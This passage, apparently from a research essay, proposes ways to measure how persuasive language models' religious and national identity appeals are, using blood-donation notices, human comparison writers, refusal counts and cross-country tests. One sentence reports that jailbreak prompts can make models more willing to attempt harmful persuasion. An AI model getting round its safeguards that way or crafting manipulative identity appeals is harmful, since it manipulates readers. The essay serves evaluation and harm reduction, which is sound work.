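Suppose one model's appeals raise willingness by 2 points among all readers, while another's raise it by 6 points among Christians and lower it by 2 among everyone else. If half the readers are Christians, both models have an average gain of 2 points. But a campaign that could send its messages only to Christians would raise their willingness three times as much with the second model, and a public notice written by that model would lower willingness among non-Christian readers.

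Akbulut and colleagues likewise favour a profile of results over a single number, because the frequency of manipulative cues in their experiments did not reliably predict success. For identity appeals, a profile would include how often the model makes them unprompted, how often it agrees to write them, and how the appeals affect each outcome for matched and mismatched audiences. It can also include counts of manipulative cues.

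The drawback is that a company has to make one decision, whether to release the model, and a long list of scores makes it easy to emphasise the good ones. The company can guard against this by setting a limit for each score in advance. For example, it could require a review if an appeal lowers warmth towards another religion by more than 2 points, however many extra donors it brings in. The company then also doesn't have to decide how many donors would make up for each point of warmth lost.

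### Skilled human writers

A model's persuasion score is easier to interpret when compared with a capable person's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether models or people persuade better overall, and results that varied widely between studies. They may have varied partly because the studies compared models with different kinds of people. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3.

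None of these groups specialises in religious or national appeals. A better comparison group would be clergy, fundraisers for religious charities and people who write recruitment campaigns for blood services. They would write notices of the same length as the model's, from the same list of facts, with a prize for the most effective ones. Readers would not be told whether a person or a model wrote each notice, as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

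The most informative comparison is of how much the appeal adds for each persuader. If a priest's plain notice raises willingness by 4 points and his Christian one by 7, his appeal adds 3. If the model's notices raise it by 6 and 7, its appeal adds 1. The two Christian notices do equally well, but the priest is better at appealing to faith, and the model makes up the difference because its notice is more persuasive without the appeal. Human persuaders in the 2026 experiments who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts. But they chose their own approach, so this doesn't show how much the approach itself added.

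### Refusal and inability

A model that produces no religious appeals may be unwilling to write them or bad at it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) offer a way to tell which in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and measured whether the models tried, not whether they succeeded. They sorted the replies into attempts to persuade, refusals, and replies that did neither, such as one in which a model that was supposed to defend a crime described how the police investigate it.

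To test identity appeals, researchers could ask each model for the same hundred notices, covering different good causes and religions. Suppose model A writes 95 of them and each appeal adds 1 point, while model B writes only 40 but each adds 3. Counting refusals as zero gives averages of 0.95 and 1.2. These averages are close even though model B's appeals are three times as effective, and model B's refusals limit the risk only as long as it keeps refusing. Kowal and colleagues found that jailbreaking, or using prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, can make models more willing to attempt harmful persuasion.

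Researchers should compare two models' efficacy only on causes for which both wrote a notice, since a model may refuse the harder ones. Human coders should also confirm that each notice contains the appeal, because a model can agree to write one and then produce something bland. Recording which groups a model refuses to appeal to can reveal unequal treatment that an average across groups would hide, such as writing to Christians as Christians but refusing to write to Muslims as Muslims.

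### Can anyone separate identity from argument?

For a believer, "helping your neighbour is part of being a Christian" may be a good argument. Someone might object that removing this appeal also removes part of the argument, so the test compares a stronger argument with a weaker one.

The objection is right that the sentence is a reason, but the test doesn't depend on denying this. It measures what naming the group adds when the factual claims and the moral request stay the same. Some appeals won't fit this design. "Our church has promised the hospital fifty donors" appeals to membership and also reports a fact, and no plain version could report that fact without mentioning the church. Researchers can still measure the effect of such a sentence, but they can't tell how much of it comes from identity and how much from information.

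The number of facts is also only one part of an argument. If the appeal works better with ten facts than with three, the reason may be that the longer list looks more impressive. Researchers would still need to compare strong and weak arguments to find out whether readers examine them more closely.

### Would the results hold in another country?

*Facilitators of and barriers to blood donation among voluntary non‐remunerated blood donors*, a review of seven studies from sub-Saharan Africa, lists religious and social responsibility among the most common reasons people give for donating. A religious appeal might work better there than in Canada, or it might add nothing because donors already have that reason in mind.

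In other countries, local writers should draft the appeals rather than translate the Canadian notices, because "helping your neighbour" may sound like scripture in one language and like advice about the family next door in another. Local readers should confirm that the plain ending doesn't sound religious. Researchers can then compare the gain from the appeal between countries, which is safer than comparing average willingness to donate, because people in different countries may use a 0–100 scale differently. They should also name the group tested when they report a result, so that readers don't mistake an effect on Canadian Christians for an effect on religious people in general.

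Chen and colleagues found that models misjudge which appeals persuade even the English-speaking users of one forum, so simulated readers are not a reliable substitute for real readers from other cultures.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

A successful test would produce a set of religious and national appeals with a measured effect for each, which a propagandist would want. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing causes such as blood donation, where success does some good. But most people approve of giving blood, so an appeal that works for blood donation may fail for a contested policy. For dangerous causes, researchers can use a simulated user, as Kowal and colleagues did, and record only whether the model attempts the appeal, without showing the result to anyone it might persuade.

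The facts in the notices must be true. If the hospital isn't short of blood, a claim that it has two days' supply left could lead people to make an unnecessary trip, so the blood service has to run the test during a real shortage or open the notices differently. Participants should agree beforehand to read notices that encourage blood donation. They should also know they can cancel an appointment without giving a reason, in case the appeal made them feel their faith required them to donate.

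Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. With the blood notices, explaining the appeal on the first day could change the attitude that researchers want to measure a month later. Nothing in the notices is false, so a full explanation can reasonably wait until the second survey. Participants who don't return can get it by message.

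Researchers should publish the design, the blood notices, the analysis code and the average results. They should be more careful with the prompts that drew the strongest appeals from a model, especially if each prompt comes with a score. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations from their 2026 experiments and withheld the rest, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Withholding prompts makes the results harder for outsiders to check, so at least one independent laboratory should be given the prompts and repeat the test.
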